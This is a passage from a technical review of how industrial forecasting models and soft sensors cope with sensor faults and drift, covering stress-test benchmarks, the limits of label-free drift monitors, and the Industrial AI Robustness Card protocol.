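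The choice between PatchTST and ModernTCN is harder for traffic. PatchTST's error was 21% lower than ModernTCN's on clean data but 4% higher under missing data, the worst fault for both models. Averaged over all eight faults, PatchTST's error was 0.587, compared with 0.639 for ModernTCN. PatchTST's error during faults was also lower when the researchers sampled mild faults more often. ModernTCN would be preferable mainly where long outages are common or expensive.

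Choosing a model by degradation alone can be a worse mistake. On the transformer data, the GRU had the lowest degradation, 1.06, but its error on clean data was 0.664, higher than DLinear's error under its most damaging fault, 0.548. The GRU also had the lowest degradation on the wind turbine data, in line with the 2025 results for recurrent networks. But DLinear, the least robust model in the 2025 results, had the lowest degradation on the traffic data.

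### A foundation model under faults

Chronos-2 is a foundation model, meaning its developers trained it on many different time series so that it could forecast new ones. Windmann and colleagues used it without training it further on the four datasets.

| Dataset | Chronos-2, clean error | Simple rule, clean error | Best trained model, clean error | Chronos-2, degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.281 | 1.23 |
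| Wind turbine | 0.401 | 0.389 | 0.336 | 1.16 |
| Transformer | 0.496 | 0.634 | 0.431 | 1.45 |
| Traffic | 0.602 | 1.270 | 0.453 | 1.91 |

Chronos-2 had the second-lowest degradation on air quality and the wind turbine, but this is little use in practice because its clean forecasts there were about as good as repeating the last reading. Its clean error on the transformer and traffic was respectable, but its degradation was the highest of the seven forecasters. On traffic, its fault-time error reached 1.150, compared with 0.932 for the worst of the trained models.

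Stuck sensors degraded Chronos-2's forecasts more than any other fault on both datasets. Windmann and colleagues offer a plausible but untested explanation that a frozen reading looks the same as a steady process, and Chronos-2 has to tell the two apart from context because it has never been trained on that system. They propose giving the model a signal that marks faulty readings and measuring whether its forecasts improve. The results cover only one foundation model, and further training on local data might change them.

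### Which faults do the most damage?

On the air quality and wind turbine datasets, the worst fault was nearly always a value fault, and in 8 of 14 cases it was noise. On the transformer and traffic datasets, missing data or stuck sensors were worst for every forecaster. Among other differences between the two pairs, the models forecast one quantity six hours ahead in the first and every channel 96 hours ahead in the second.

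To separate these influences, the researchers ran four versions of the transformer task with the same inputs and faults. The models forecast either all seven channels or only the oil temperature, and either 96 or 6 hours ahead.

Whether the worst fault was an availability fault or a value fault depended more on the number of targets than on the horizon. With seven targets, it was an availability fault for all seven forecasters at 96 hours and for all except DLinear at six hours, when DLinear's worst fault was a value fault. With one target, it was a value fault for every forecaster at both horizons.

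Averaging probably explains much of this. If one of seven sensors is noisy, the forecasts for the other six may stay accurate and keep the average error down. An outage affects all seven at once.

Degradation was by far the highest, at 5.6 to 7.5, when models forecast only the oil temperature six hours ahead. It was 1.2 to 1.6 when they forecast all seven channels at the same horizon. In the oil-temperature test, DLinear's squared error rose from 0.018 to 0.112, so its typical error grew about 2.5 times as large. Oil temperature changes slowly, so a good short forecast stays close to the latest readings, and errors in those readings easily spoil it. Many plant models also predict a single slow variable a few hours ahead, so they may be more fragile than the main results suggest. This experiment used one dataset and one training run per version.

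### Training models to withstand faults

Windmann and colleagues tested seven methods for making forecasters more robust, comparing each model with and without the method. Five of them gave the most informative results:

- Adversarial training adds worst-case perturbations to the training inputs.
- Randomised training adds random perturbations instead.
- Fault augmentation adds simulated faults from the separate training set of seven.
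- An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models.
- Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the current window, then reverses the scaling in the forecast.

The researchers ran all training three times with different random seeds. The table gives the range of the average change in degradation across the three runs, where negative numbers mean better robustness.

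| Method | Air quality | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | about 0 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Randomised training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | about 0 | 0 to +0.01 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | about 0 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Ensemble | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0 | about −0.02 |
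| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |

Adversarial and randomised training helped on the two datasets where value faults did the most damage, and the most fragile models gained the most. In the first run on air quality, adversarial training cut DLinear's degradation from 1.63 to 1.29 but hardly changed the GRU's. DLinear's error during faults was then about 0.43, still well above the 0.35 of a GRU with ordinary training, so switching to the GRU would have helped more on this dataset than adversarially training DLinear.

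Degradation can also fall because the clean forecast gets worse. Randomised training reduced TSMixer's degradation on air quality by 0.04 in the first run, but it raised the clean error from 0.359 to 0.464 and the fault-time error by almost the same amount.

Fault augmentation lowered average degradation on the traffic dataset in every run, but the whole gain came from PatchTST. Its degradation fell by 0.09 to 0.24, while that of the other four models rose by about 0.01 on average. The method may still be worthwhile for PatchTST, which had the lowest clean error on this dataset. In two of the three runs, augmentation brought PatchTST's fault-time error below that of ModernTCN with ordinary training.

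Ensembles reduced absolute error most reliably. They lowered the average error on clean data for all four datasets in all three runs, and the average error during faults in 11 of those 12 cases. However, the plant has to train and run several models.

RevIN increased average degradation and fault-time error on every dataset in every run, although it lowered the clean error on the transformer and traffic data. Suppose a sensor that a model both reads and forecasts reads 3 °C too high throughout the window. RevIN subtracts the window's mean, which is also 3 °C too high, so the network receives the same input as it would without the fault. RevIN then adds the mean back, and the forecast is 3 °C too high. Windmann and colleagues likewise suggest that faults distort the window's mean and standard deviation, but their comparison does not isolate this cause. When they drew mild faults more often,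 RevIN reduced the average fault-time error on the transformer data, because its better clean accuracy then outweighed the extra degradation under faults.

The other two methods helped little. Randomised smoothing, which averages forecasts over noisy copies of the input, had almost no effect on most models. Adaptive robust loss, which changes how heavily training penalises large errors, raised the average error during faults on three of the four datasets in every run.

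### Similar accuracy, different robustness

On each dataset, the same model had the lowest clean error, the lowest degradation and the lowest fault-time error in all three runs. Degradation varied by no more than 0.12 across runs for 18 of the 20 combinations of trained model and dataset.

PatchTST on air quality was an exception. Its degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 in the three runs, while its clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338. In the second run, the selection procedure had picked a larger network with a high learning rate, and a single spike in the readings could disrupt its forecasts.

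In that run, 14 versions of PatchTST had clean validation errors within 3% of the best. Four of them combined the larger network with the highest learning rate. Their average degradation was 2.39, and spikes degraded them most. The other ten averaged 1.33, and noise degraded them most. Clean test errors in the two groups were almost equal, at 0.340 and 0.336. This is stronger evidence for stress testing than the small differences between the best models of each type, because an engineer could install a fragile version without seeing any sign of it in the usual accuracy figures.

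A plant can reduce this risk by adding simulated faults to the validation data before choosing a version. When Windmann and colleagues did this for the seven robustness methods, they chose a different version in 18 of 28 cases, and average error on clean data hardly changed. On air quality, the average benefit of fault augmentation grew from 0.04 to 0.09. However, the validation and test faults were of the same kinds, so the gain could be smaller for unanticipated faults.

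### How far do the results reach?

All these results come from single simulated faults, and neither forecasting benchmark compares them with recorded sensor failures. The models' weights also stayed fixed during testing, so the results do not show how a system that retrains itself would respond to a broken sensor.

The benchmarks include little data from the process industries. The 2025 benchmark includes two water test rigs, and SensorFault-Bench has a wind turbine and an electrical transformer but no chemical plant or fermenter. The forecasters also receive past values of the quantity they predict. A soft sensor for penicillin usually has no such continuous record and must rely on other instruments, so a fault in one of them could matter more.

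Both benchmarks score single forecasts, not prediction intervals, but the effect of a fault on 90% intervals can be estimated. Suppose the intervals keep the same width during the fault and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with and without it. Coverage would then fall to about 89% at a degradation of 1.06, the GRU's figure on the wind turbine. It would fall to about 76% at a degradation of 2, and to about 49% at 6.2, DLinear's figure on oil temperature. Faults that push all forecasts in one direction would change these estimates, and intervals that widen during a fault could keep more of their coverage. Engineers can measure the effect directly by recording coverage and interval width in the same stress tests.

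## Which failures does each of the three methods catch, and which escape them all?

In a small artificial process, it is possible to calculate exactly what each method would show. Suppose two sensors measure a and b, and the quantity to predict is

y = 2a + b + noise

where a, b and the noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model has learned the correct formula and returns 2a + b. Its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise, and its 90% interval extends 1.645 either side of the estimate. A third sensor, c, varies in the same way as a and b, but the model does not use it.

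### Five changes, calculated exactly

In the table, D is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between old and new readings for the sensor that changed most, computed over very long windows. Error and coverage are what an engineer would measure against laboratory results.

| Change | D | Mean squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Sensor a reads 1 too high | 0.38 | 5 | 36% |
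| Sensor a sticks at its mean | 0.50 | 5 | 54% |
| True coefficient of a becomes 3 | 0 | 2 | 76% |
| Unused sensor c moves by 3 | 0.87 | 1 | 90% |
| Laboratory reads 2 too high | 0 | 5 | 36% |

When sensor a reads 1 too high, the model returns 2(a + 1) + b, which is 2 too high. The squared error averages 2² + 1 = 5. The interval contains the true value only if the noise lies between 0.355 and 3.645, which has a probability of 36%.

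If sensor a sticks at its mean, the model returns b alone. Its errors have a variance of 2² + 1 = 5, so the mean squared error is the same as for the offset. Coverage is higher because the error stays small whenever the true a is near its mean. A range check misses this fault because the frozen value is within the sensor's normal range. A distribution test or a check for repeated values would find it.

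Sensor c has the largest D but no effect on the estimates, while the changed coefficient doubles the squared error and leaves D at zero. The size of a drift statistic is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model has lost. In a stress test, adding 1 to the archived readings of a gives a degradation of 5, while adding 3 to those of c gives a degradation of 1, meaning no loss of accuracy. Engineers then know that an alarm from a is urgent and an alarm from c is not, although the test cannot show whether a is faulty today.

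The interval is 3.29 wide in every row, and an ensemble would hardly do better. Suppose engineers fit many linear models, each to its own sample of 1,000 records. The variance of their predictions for given readings a and b is roughly (1 + a² + b²)/1,000, which averages 0.003 in normal operation. The average rises to 0.004 when a reads 1 too high and falls to 0.002 when a sticks at its mean, so the frozen sensor makes the ensemble look slightly more certain. Both changes are tiny compared with the noise variance of 1.

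### A new operating condition

Now suppose the plant runs at a = 5 for a week. In 1,000 training records, the highest value of a would probably be a little over 3. The formula still holds, so the linear model stays accurate.

A decision tree would fail at a = 5 because it predicts averages of the training values. It would return roughly the value it predicts at a = 3, which is about 4 too low. Every tree in a random forest has the same limit, so the spread of their predictions stays small. An interval of the original width would contain the true value about 1% of the time. Neural networks trained from different random starting points may extrapolate to very different values at a = 5, or they may all extrapolate similarly.

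A range check on *a* would flag the first of these readings, even for the linear model, whose estimates are still good.

### Failures and methods

The example covers only simple cases, but the same reasoning applies to the types of failure found in plants.

| Failure | Input monitoring | Interval width | Measured error and coverage | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor offset | Detects it if it is large compared with normal variation | Often unchanged | Detect it | Show the likely loss |
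| Stuck sensor | Detects it, but not with a range check alone | May even narrow | Detect it | Show the likely loss |
| New operating condition | Detects it if a sensor measures the condition | Grows only if the models disagree there | Detect it | Need real records or a simulator |
| Changed process relation | Misses it if the inputs stay the same | Unchanged if the inputs stay the same | Detect it, often slowly | Need real records or a simulator |
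| Faulty reference measurement | Misses it | Unchanged | Make a sound model look bad | Do not cover it |
| Harmless input change | Raises a false alarm | May grow | Confirm that the model is accurate | Show that the loss is small |

Once the model is running, input monitoring and interval width need no new reference measurements, but measured error and coverage need a steady supply. Stress tests use archived measurements. The entries for interval width assume that the intervals are not adjusted to recent errors, because adaptive intervals widen after any run of misses, including those caused by laboratory errors.

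### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a changed relation

If a monitor uses only inputs and raises an alarm in 5% of windows when nothing has changed, it will still raise an alarm in 5% of windows after the coefficient of *a* goes from 2 to 3, because the distribution of *a* and *b* stays the same. Its alarms therefore carry no information about whether the relation has changed.

A cleverer calculation does not help. The estimates of a fixed model, the width of its intervals and the disagreement within an ensemble all follow from the inputs, so their distributions stay the same too. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves this for any combination of uncertainty scores from a fixed model. The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

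detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ distance between old and new input distributions

If the distance is zero, detection is no better than chance. The distance has to cover all inputs jointly, including the correlations between sensors.

Sanderink also tested the argument on images. Averaging uncertainty scores over 10,000 pictures identified batches of corrupted pictures with an AUC of 0.955. When the pictures stayed the same and only their correct labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

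Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, found much the same on ten datasets. They changed the relation between inputs and labels so severely that accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, the AUC of their label-free monitor stayed within 0.03 of its value without this change. On the tenth, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79. A change in the relation alone cannot cause such a rise, so the cause was probably either chance, since the test used only two random seeds, or a side effect on the inputs.

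The same limit applies to models that estimate another model's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that trains an error estimator and uses its output in place of the true error. In the linear example, such an estimator would learn from clean data that the squared error averages 1 for all readings, and it would still return 1 after the coefficient changed.

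Developers of label-free monitors know about this limit. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that these methods rely on the assumption that the inputs and the relation often change together. This is plausible in many plants. For example, a new strain of fungus that makes more penicillin will probably also consume oxygen and give off heat at different rates, which would alter the air and coolant readings. An input monitor may then raise an alarm, but the inputs alone do not show whether the relation has also changed.

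### What gets round the limit

Engineers can detect a changed relation only with a measurement that depends on y. A second sensor on a would reveal a fault in the first because their readings would disagree, but the readings would still agree after a change in the coefficient. Detecting that change requires a sensor that responds to the product itself, as an optical probe in the broth might. Even a rough instrument can help if its errors stay stable.

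Physical balances work in a similar way. The carbon fed to a fermenter has to end up in the product, the cells, the waste gas or the remaining broth. If a new strain turns more sugar into penicillin, less carbon is left for everything else, and the measured flows no longer match the soft sensor's estimate. The mismatch is detectable only if it exceeds the combined error of the flow measurements, a condition that is hard to meet when the product holds only a small share of the carbon.

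Reference measurements are the most direct evidence, but how many are needed depends heavily on the failure and on how engineers analyse the errors. The figures below are for the linear example and assume independent errors, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

| Failure | What engineers test | Results needed | Time at two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a reads 1 too high | Mean error | 2 | 1 day |
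| Sensor a sticks at its mean | Mean squared error | 5 | 2.5 days |
| Coefficient of a becomes 3 | Share of misses | about 40 | 20 days |
| Coefficient of a becomes 3 | Mean squared error | 25 | 12.5 days |
| Coefficient of a becomes 3 | Correlation of error with a | about 13 | 6.5 days |

The changed coefficient takes longer to detect because it makes the estimates too low when a is positive and too high when a is negative, so the mean error stays at zero. Counting misses is the slowest method because it reduces each result to a yes or a no. A plot of the errors against each sensor is faster and also shows where the problem is.

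*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method for classification, which also uses more of the information in each result. Its index is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. Suppose a failure predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 at first and only 0.6 later. It is still right every time, so its error rate has not changed, but the index has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. Despite the word "uncertainty" in the title, the method needs the true answer for every prediction it checks.

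Once a few laboratory results exist, sensor readings without matching results can make a test somewhat more likely to detect a change. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) reports simulations in which the relation between inputs and output changed but the inputs did not. A test combining both kinds of data detected the change significantly more often than one that did not use the paper's method.

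Partial results can also reveal failures sooner. Sanderink studied a model that ranks shares by their expected returns over 20 trading days. A control chart that used returns from unfinished periods identified failures a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of complete results. The evidence comes from historical simulations on at most 100 shares, but the idea suits forecasts in a plant, where engineers can check the first hour of a six-hour wind-power forecast as soon as that hour has passed.

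Even when every prediction can be checked against a reference value, a monitor based on errors can miss a change in the relation between inputs and target. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* warns that a model's loss is only loosely linked to this kind of drift, and that the link depends on the type of model. For example, a model that ignored sensor a and returned only b would have a mean squared error of 5 whether the true coefficient of a was 2 or −2. If the coefficient changed from 2 to −2, a controller that relied on the old effect of a would push the process the wrong way.

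### When the laboratory is wrong

The errors have the same distribution whether the laboratory reads 2 too high, sensor a reads 1 too low, or an unmeasured impurity raises the true y by 2. An input monitor can identify the sensor fault because the readings of a shift, but it cannot distinguish between the other two causes. To tell those apart, technicians can send the laboratory a sample of known concentration or have a second laboratory repeat an analysis.

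Random laboratory errors can be mistaken for a change in the true coefficient. If the laboratory becomes less precise and adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 1, the measured squared error rises to 2 and measured coverage falls to 76%, the same figures as for a true coefficient of 3. The plot of errors against sensor a is useful again, because the correlation is about 0.7 if the coefficient has changed and zero if the laboratory has become noisier.

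Engineers' response to a laboratory fault can turn it into a model fault. Suppose they recalibrate the intervals on results that are 2 too high. The half-width grows from 1.645 to about 3.28, and the intervals then contain the true value 99.9% of the time. This makes them needlessly wide but does no other harm. Retraining is worse because the new model learns to add 2 to every estimate. Its measured error returns to 1 and its measured coverage to 90%, but its intervals actually contain the true value 36% of the time. As long as the laboratory keeps reading 2 too high, comparisons with its results will make the model look sound.

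### Three years of gas-sensor data

Long-term real-world records show how accuracy and uncertainty change together. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) used a public dataset from an industrial test rig, where 16 chemical sensors recorded 13,910 runs over 36 months. The task was to identify which of six gases was present. The sensors aged and outside conditions changed during that time, so the data combine sensor drift with other changes.

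The researchers trained seven classifiers on a random half of the runs from the first ten months, validated them on the other half, and tested them on months 11 to 36 without retraining. The classifiers included a support vector machine, a decision tree, a random forest and three versions of a neural network.

Accuracy fell sharply for all the models. Confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to its chosen answer, fell along with accuracy for only some of them, most clearly the random forest. An operator watching confidence would have had a warning about the random forest, but not about the models whose confidence stayed high.

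Jourdan and colleagues also measured calibration. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. All seven classifiers were well calibrated on the validation runs but much less so on the later ones. The random forest's calibration deteriorated least, followed by that of the support vector machine and an ensemble of ten neural networks. The researchers suggest that each member of an ensemble overfits different details of the training data, so the members' predictions differ more when the data change.

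Good calibration at the start therefore did not predict good calibration later. The random split probably also made the initial calibration look better than it was. The researchers compared confidence with accuracy in hindsight and recommended confidence as a drift signal, but they did not measure how many false alarms it would raise. Several kinds of drift occurred together, so it is unclear from the results whether the forest's confidence responded to the ageing sensors or to something else.

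### Uncertainty as a drift signal

Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, used a neural network's uncertainty to detect drift. Their software calculates the uncertainty of each prediction with Monte Carlo dropout and passes it to ADWIN in place of the prediction error. When ADWIN signals a change, the software requests true labels for recent data and retrains the network.

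The motivating example is a factory that wants a model to replace manual inspection at the end of a production line. Once inspection stops, the factory no longer gets a continuous supply of true labels. Testing every sensor for drift would lead to expensive relabelling whenever an irrelevant sensor changed, as with sensor c in the linear example. A network that gives such a sensor no weight will not become more uncertain when the sensor's readings change.

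On two synthetic datasets, the uncertainty detector found every harmful change and raised no false alarms. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the inputs also found every harmful change but raised 17 and 11 false alarms. Their average delays were shorter, at 66 and 50 examples, compared with 133 and 247 for the uncertainty detector. Baier and colleagues created the harmful changes by altering the distribution of some inputs, which explains how a method without true answers could detect them. They acknowledge that the uncertainty detector cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) alone and assume that such changes are rare.

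When predictions on real data were sorted into ten groups by uncertainty, the more uncertain groups had higher error. This supports using uncertainty to rank predictions, for example to decide which products an inspector should check. It is weaker evidence that average uncertainty follows average error over time, because the model can become less accurate on all cases while the difficult ones remain the most uncertain.

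The datasets included the gas-sensor record. The metric for predictions was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| When the network was retrained | Number of retrainings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.255 |
| At random times | 39 | 0.472 |
| At equal intervals | 39 | 0.469 |
| When uncertainty changed | 39 | 0.484 |
| When the true error rate changed | 49 | 0.480 |

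On this record, retraining at random times gave about 95% of the improvement that the uncertainty detector achieved, so the timing mattered far less than retraining at all. Timing made more difference when the network predicted demand for rental bicycles. The typical error was 130 bicycles per hour with the uncertainty detector and 145 with five retrainings at equal intervals.

*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better uncertainty estimates improve drift detection. It combined ADWIN with five ways of estimating uncertainty on seven real data streams. One method, SWAG, which averages over many plausible sets of network weights, was clearly the best calibrated on nearly all streams. But its classification scores were hardly better than those of an ordinary network that used its own output probabilities.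 Compared with the same number of retrainings at equal intervals, SWAG-triggered retraining was clearly better on three streams, including the gas sensors, and worse on two.

On real data, both studies scored the retrained model, not the detector, so the same caution applies as for Khan and Sadaoui's comparison.

### Later detectors without labels

More recent methods test how easily a model can be made to contradict its own predictions. Nguyen and colleagues developed one for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that use a table of labelled examples to classify new rows without further training. Their monitor briefly retrains the last layers to stay correct on a set of known examples while giving different answers from the original model on the new batch. These goals conflict when the new data is familiar. The network can meet both more easily when the data is unfamiliar,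 which lowers its error on the known examples, so the monitor raises an alarm when that error is unusually low.

The researchers tested the monitor on 14 datasets and counted a change as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Averaged over the datasets, the version for one of the two foundation models caught 95% of harmful changes but also raised false alarms for 43% of harmless ones. A much simpler signal, the probability of the model's chosen class, caught 95% as well, with false alarms for 55% of harmless changes. The researchers used examples of known shifts to choose a training setting, which may have inflated the monitor's results.

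Some false alarms are unavoidable when a monitor has no access to ground truth. Accuracy falls when more of the data fall in regions where the model makes mistakes. The monitor cannot locate these regions, so it also raises alarms when data move between regions where the model is reliable.

How well disagreement reveals drift also depends on the type of model. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an ensemble on two halves of each new batch, with the model's own answers reversed. They then compared how much the members disagreed. On one synthetic stream with abrupt changes, an ensemble of neural networks needed 490 examples on average to detect a change and raised no false alarms, while an ensemble of decision trees needed 2,000 and raised 18. The Page–Hinkley test, which uses true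 answers, needed only 170 but raised 8 false alarms. The researchers attribute the tree ensemble's results to the way its trees learn, mostly adding branches and seldom revising old ones.

Unlike the drift test, the ensembles use true labels, because each one learns faster when its current error is high. This may let the networks detect changes in the classification rule itself. A plant without regular reference measurements could not train its ensemble this way.

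High scores for label-free detectors also depend on what changed. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores, which combine missed changes and false alarms, between 0.80 and 1.00. The drift in its tests came from new classes, such as radio signals from a place that the model had never learned. These signals changed the inputs as well as the relation between inputs and labels, so the detector could find evidence of the drift in the inputs.

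Together, the studies suggest that predictive uncertainty rises with error mainly when new inputs lie where a model has little data or where its predictions are already doubtful. Uncertainty can stay the same when a faulty sensor reports familiar values, and it must stay the same when only the relation between inputs and output changes. Most of the tests involved classification, so their results may not apply to soft sensors.

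### Failures that escape every check

Some failures escape all three methods even when a plant has regular laboratory results. For example, a relation may change in only part of the operating range. Suppose the coefficient of a becomes 3 only when a is above 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the plant takes two laboratory samples a day at random times, one falls in that range about every 22 days. Most intervals in that range miss the true value, but overall coverage drops by less than 2 percentage points.

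*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses this problem by choosing where to take scarce reference measurements. In the example, two or three samples taken deliberately while a is above 2 would probably be enough, because the estimates there are too low by more than 2 on average.

Errors that a sensor and the laboratory share are harder to find. Suppose technicians calibrate both with the same faulty standard, and after a year sensor a reads 1 too high and the laboratory 2 too high. The model's estimates are then also 2 too high, so measured coverage stays at 90%. If engineers also renew the drift monitor's reference window every month, each comparison covers a shift of only a twelfth of a standard deviation, which gives a D of about 0.03. The threshold for two windows of 1,000 independent readings is 0.061. Only a comparison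 with an independent standard, or with the original reference window, would reveal the fault.

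## How can the three be combined into one protocol?

Drift monitoring, prediction intervals and stress tests share much of their preparation because each needs a clean record of past readings and a clear statement of the conditions the model should handle. The Industrial AI Robustness Card (IARC) is a template with a measuring procedure that combines the three for a single model. Windmann and colleagues, from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, Siemens and a Fraunhofer institute, published it in December 2025 with code and a completed example.

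A revised version from 2026, IARC-TS, adds operating-domain monitoring and monitoring triggers, which are preset thresholds that start a named action when crossed. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) has accepted this version. Apart from these two additions, the description of the card below follows the December 2025 version.

### What the card adds to earlier templates

A model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describes an AI model's purpose, performance and limits. IBM's FactSheets, from the same year, serve a similar purpose. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* lists the usual fields of a model card, including decision thresholds and robustness checks. The template leaves the choice of checks open, so a developer could fill in both fields for a soft sensor without simulating a broken probe.

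*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) linked such reports to the EU's draft AI law. Windmann and colleagues object that most templates still give little guidance on designing robustness tests, checking calibration or setting up monitoring, so their card includes instructions for producing the evidence in each field. The card has five groups of fields.

| Group | Contents | Entry for the penicillin example |
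|---|---|---|
| General information | Model, dataset, version, date and provider | An LSTM network, the IndPenSim data, penicillin in grams per litre |
| Intended use | Approved and excluded uses | Research on simulated fermentations; no production use or control of equipment |
| Data | Origin, preparation, quality and operating domain | Density plots that compare each scenario with the training data |
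| Evaluation | Accuracy, uncertainty and stress-test results | A radar plot of the current and earlier versions under each scenario |
| Limitations | Known weaknesses of the model and data | Synthetic data; no trial in a live control loop |

### Preparing the data

The procedure starts with data quality. For each sensor, engineers calculate the share of missing readings and basic statistics both before and after cleaning the data, because cleaning can hide faults. If the software fills gaps with the last valid reading, a sensor that sent no readings 10% of the time will show flat stretches instead of missing values. Engineers also compare different periods of the archive to find out whether the readings were already drifting. They later use these results to choose stress scenarios, with the longest real gap as a guide to how long a simulated one should be.

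Next, engineers make the evaluation repeatable. They fix the random seeds, which determine how the software splits the data and sets the network's starting weights. They also record the code and library versions, and give each dataset an identifier that links the raw data to the cleaning steps and splits. Without these records, engineers can't tell whether a higher error next year comes from the model or from a new way of filling in missing values.

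A fixed seed makes one result repeatable but does not show how much results vary from seed to seed. In SensorFault-Bench, for example, one of PatchTST's three training runs on air quality produced a far more fragile model than the other two. A card based on only one of those runs could have been seriously misleading. The instructions do not require several runs, but plants that can do them should report how much the results vary.

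Engineers then split the data by time or by batch, with a gap between the sets. The instructions leave the gap's length to the user, but the minimum depends on the model's window. The penicillin model in the case study reads 90 time steps and forecasts the next 30, so each example spans 120 steps. If a new example starts at every step of a continuous record, engineers have to drop 119 examples between two sets to keep them from sharing any readings, which is almost 24 hours at one reading every 12 minutes. Readings on either side of the gap may still be similar, so a slow process needs a longer gap.

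Splitting by batch avoids the overlap, but the choice of batches determines what the test measures. In the IndPenSim data, engineers could include batches from all three control strategies in every set, and the test would measure accuracy under familiar conditions. If they instead kept all the batches with an automatic controller for testing, it would measure how well the model performs under a new control strategy. Under the card's procedure, the familiar batches would be the baseline and the new strategy would be a stress scenario.

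Prediction intervals may need a further set of data for calibration. Drift monitors need fault-free data too, and engineers should set alarm thresholds on one part of it and count false alarms on another. A plant with few batches will struggle to supply all these sets. Using the test set to choose thresholds as well would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

### From operating domain to stress scenarios

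The operating domain should cover equipment, operating modes and environmental conditions. Windmann and colleagues suggest defining its limits with either a hand-set range for each sensor or a kernel density estimate of the training data.

This choice affects the next step, where engineers look for parts of the domain that the training data do not cover. Suppose a fermenter has to work with cooling water between 5 and 25 °C, but the training data contain nothing below 10 °C. With limits set by hand, the gap is obvious, and engineers can collect winter data, add a cold-water scenario or restrict the model to warmer water. With limits drawn around the training data, 7 °C falls outside the domain, so engineers find no gap. Hand-set limits are therefore better for planning tests, while a density estimate is better for checking live readings because it can also detect unusual combinations of values.

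Engineers add the gaps to the scenario catalogue, the list of conditions under which they will test the model. Data-quality records supply other entries, such as a probe that often freezes. Engineers use real records first and fill the remaining places with simulated faults.

Engineers then measure how far each scenario lies from the training data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Wasserstein distance, and rank the scenarios or sensors by that distance. If they use the Wasserstein distance, they first have to rescale the sensor readings. Otherwise a shift of 2,000 pascals will rank far above one of 2 °C, even if the pressure normally varies by 10,000 pascals and the temperature by only 1 °C.

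The ranking shows which scenarios are unusual, but not which ones increase the model's error. In the artificial process described earlier, where y = 2a + b + noise, the largest distance came from sensor c, which the model does not use. Engineers should therefore list the distance and the error for each scenario side by side. If the error is large and the distance small, a drift monitor will probably be slow to detect the problem.

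### Accuracy and uncertainty in every scenario

Before running the scenarios, engineers choose a method for estimating uncertainty and, if necessary, calibrate it on separate data. For a classifier, Windmann and colleagues mention temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. For prediction intervals, engineers can adjust the predicted quantiles until the right share of calibration values falls below each one. Windmann and colleagues do not require conformal prediction.

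The software then calculates the same measures for the ordinary test data and for every scenario. For soft sensors and forecasters, these include coverage, mean interval width and a score such as the weighted interval score, which combines several intervals:

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (K + ½)

Here y is the true value, m is the median estimate, K is the number of intervals, and ISₖ is the interval score at miss rate αₖ. Suppose a soft sensor estimates 20 grams of penicillin per litre, with a 50% interval of 19 to 21 and a 90% interval of 18 to 22.

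| True value | Score of 50% interval | Score of 90% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 23 | 10 | 24 | 2.08 |

Lower is better. The score measures the whole set of intervals, so a model cannot do well by getting only the 90% interval right.

One option for failure predictors is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). A predicted 90% chance of failure scores 0.01 if the machine fails and 0.81 if it keeps running.

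For simulated faults, engineers repeat the test at several severities and plot each measure against severity. They can also combine the results into one robustness score, as in the 2025 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, though this has the drawbacks already described. Either way, the aim is to find the scenarios where the model performs worst and relate them to the operating domain. If the soft sensor fails mainly when dissolved oxygen is low, engineers can collect more low-oxygen data, monitor oxygen more closely or accept the risk.

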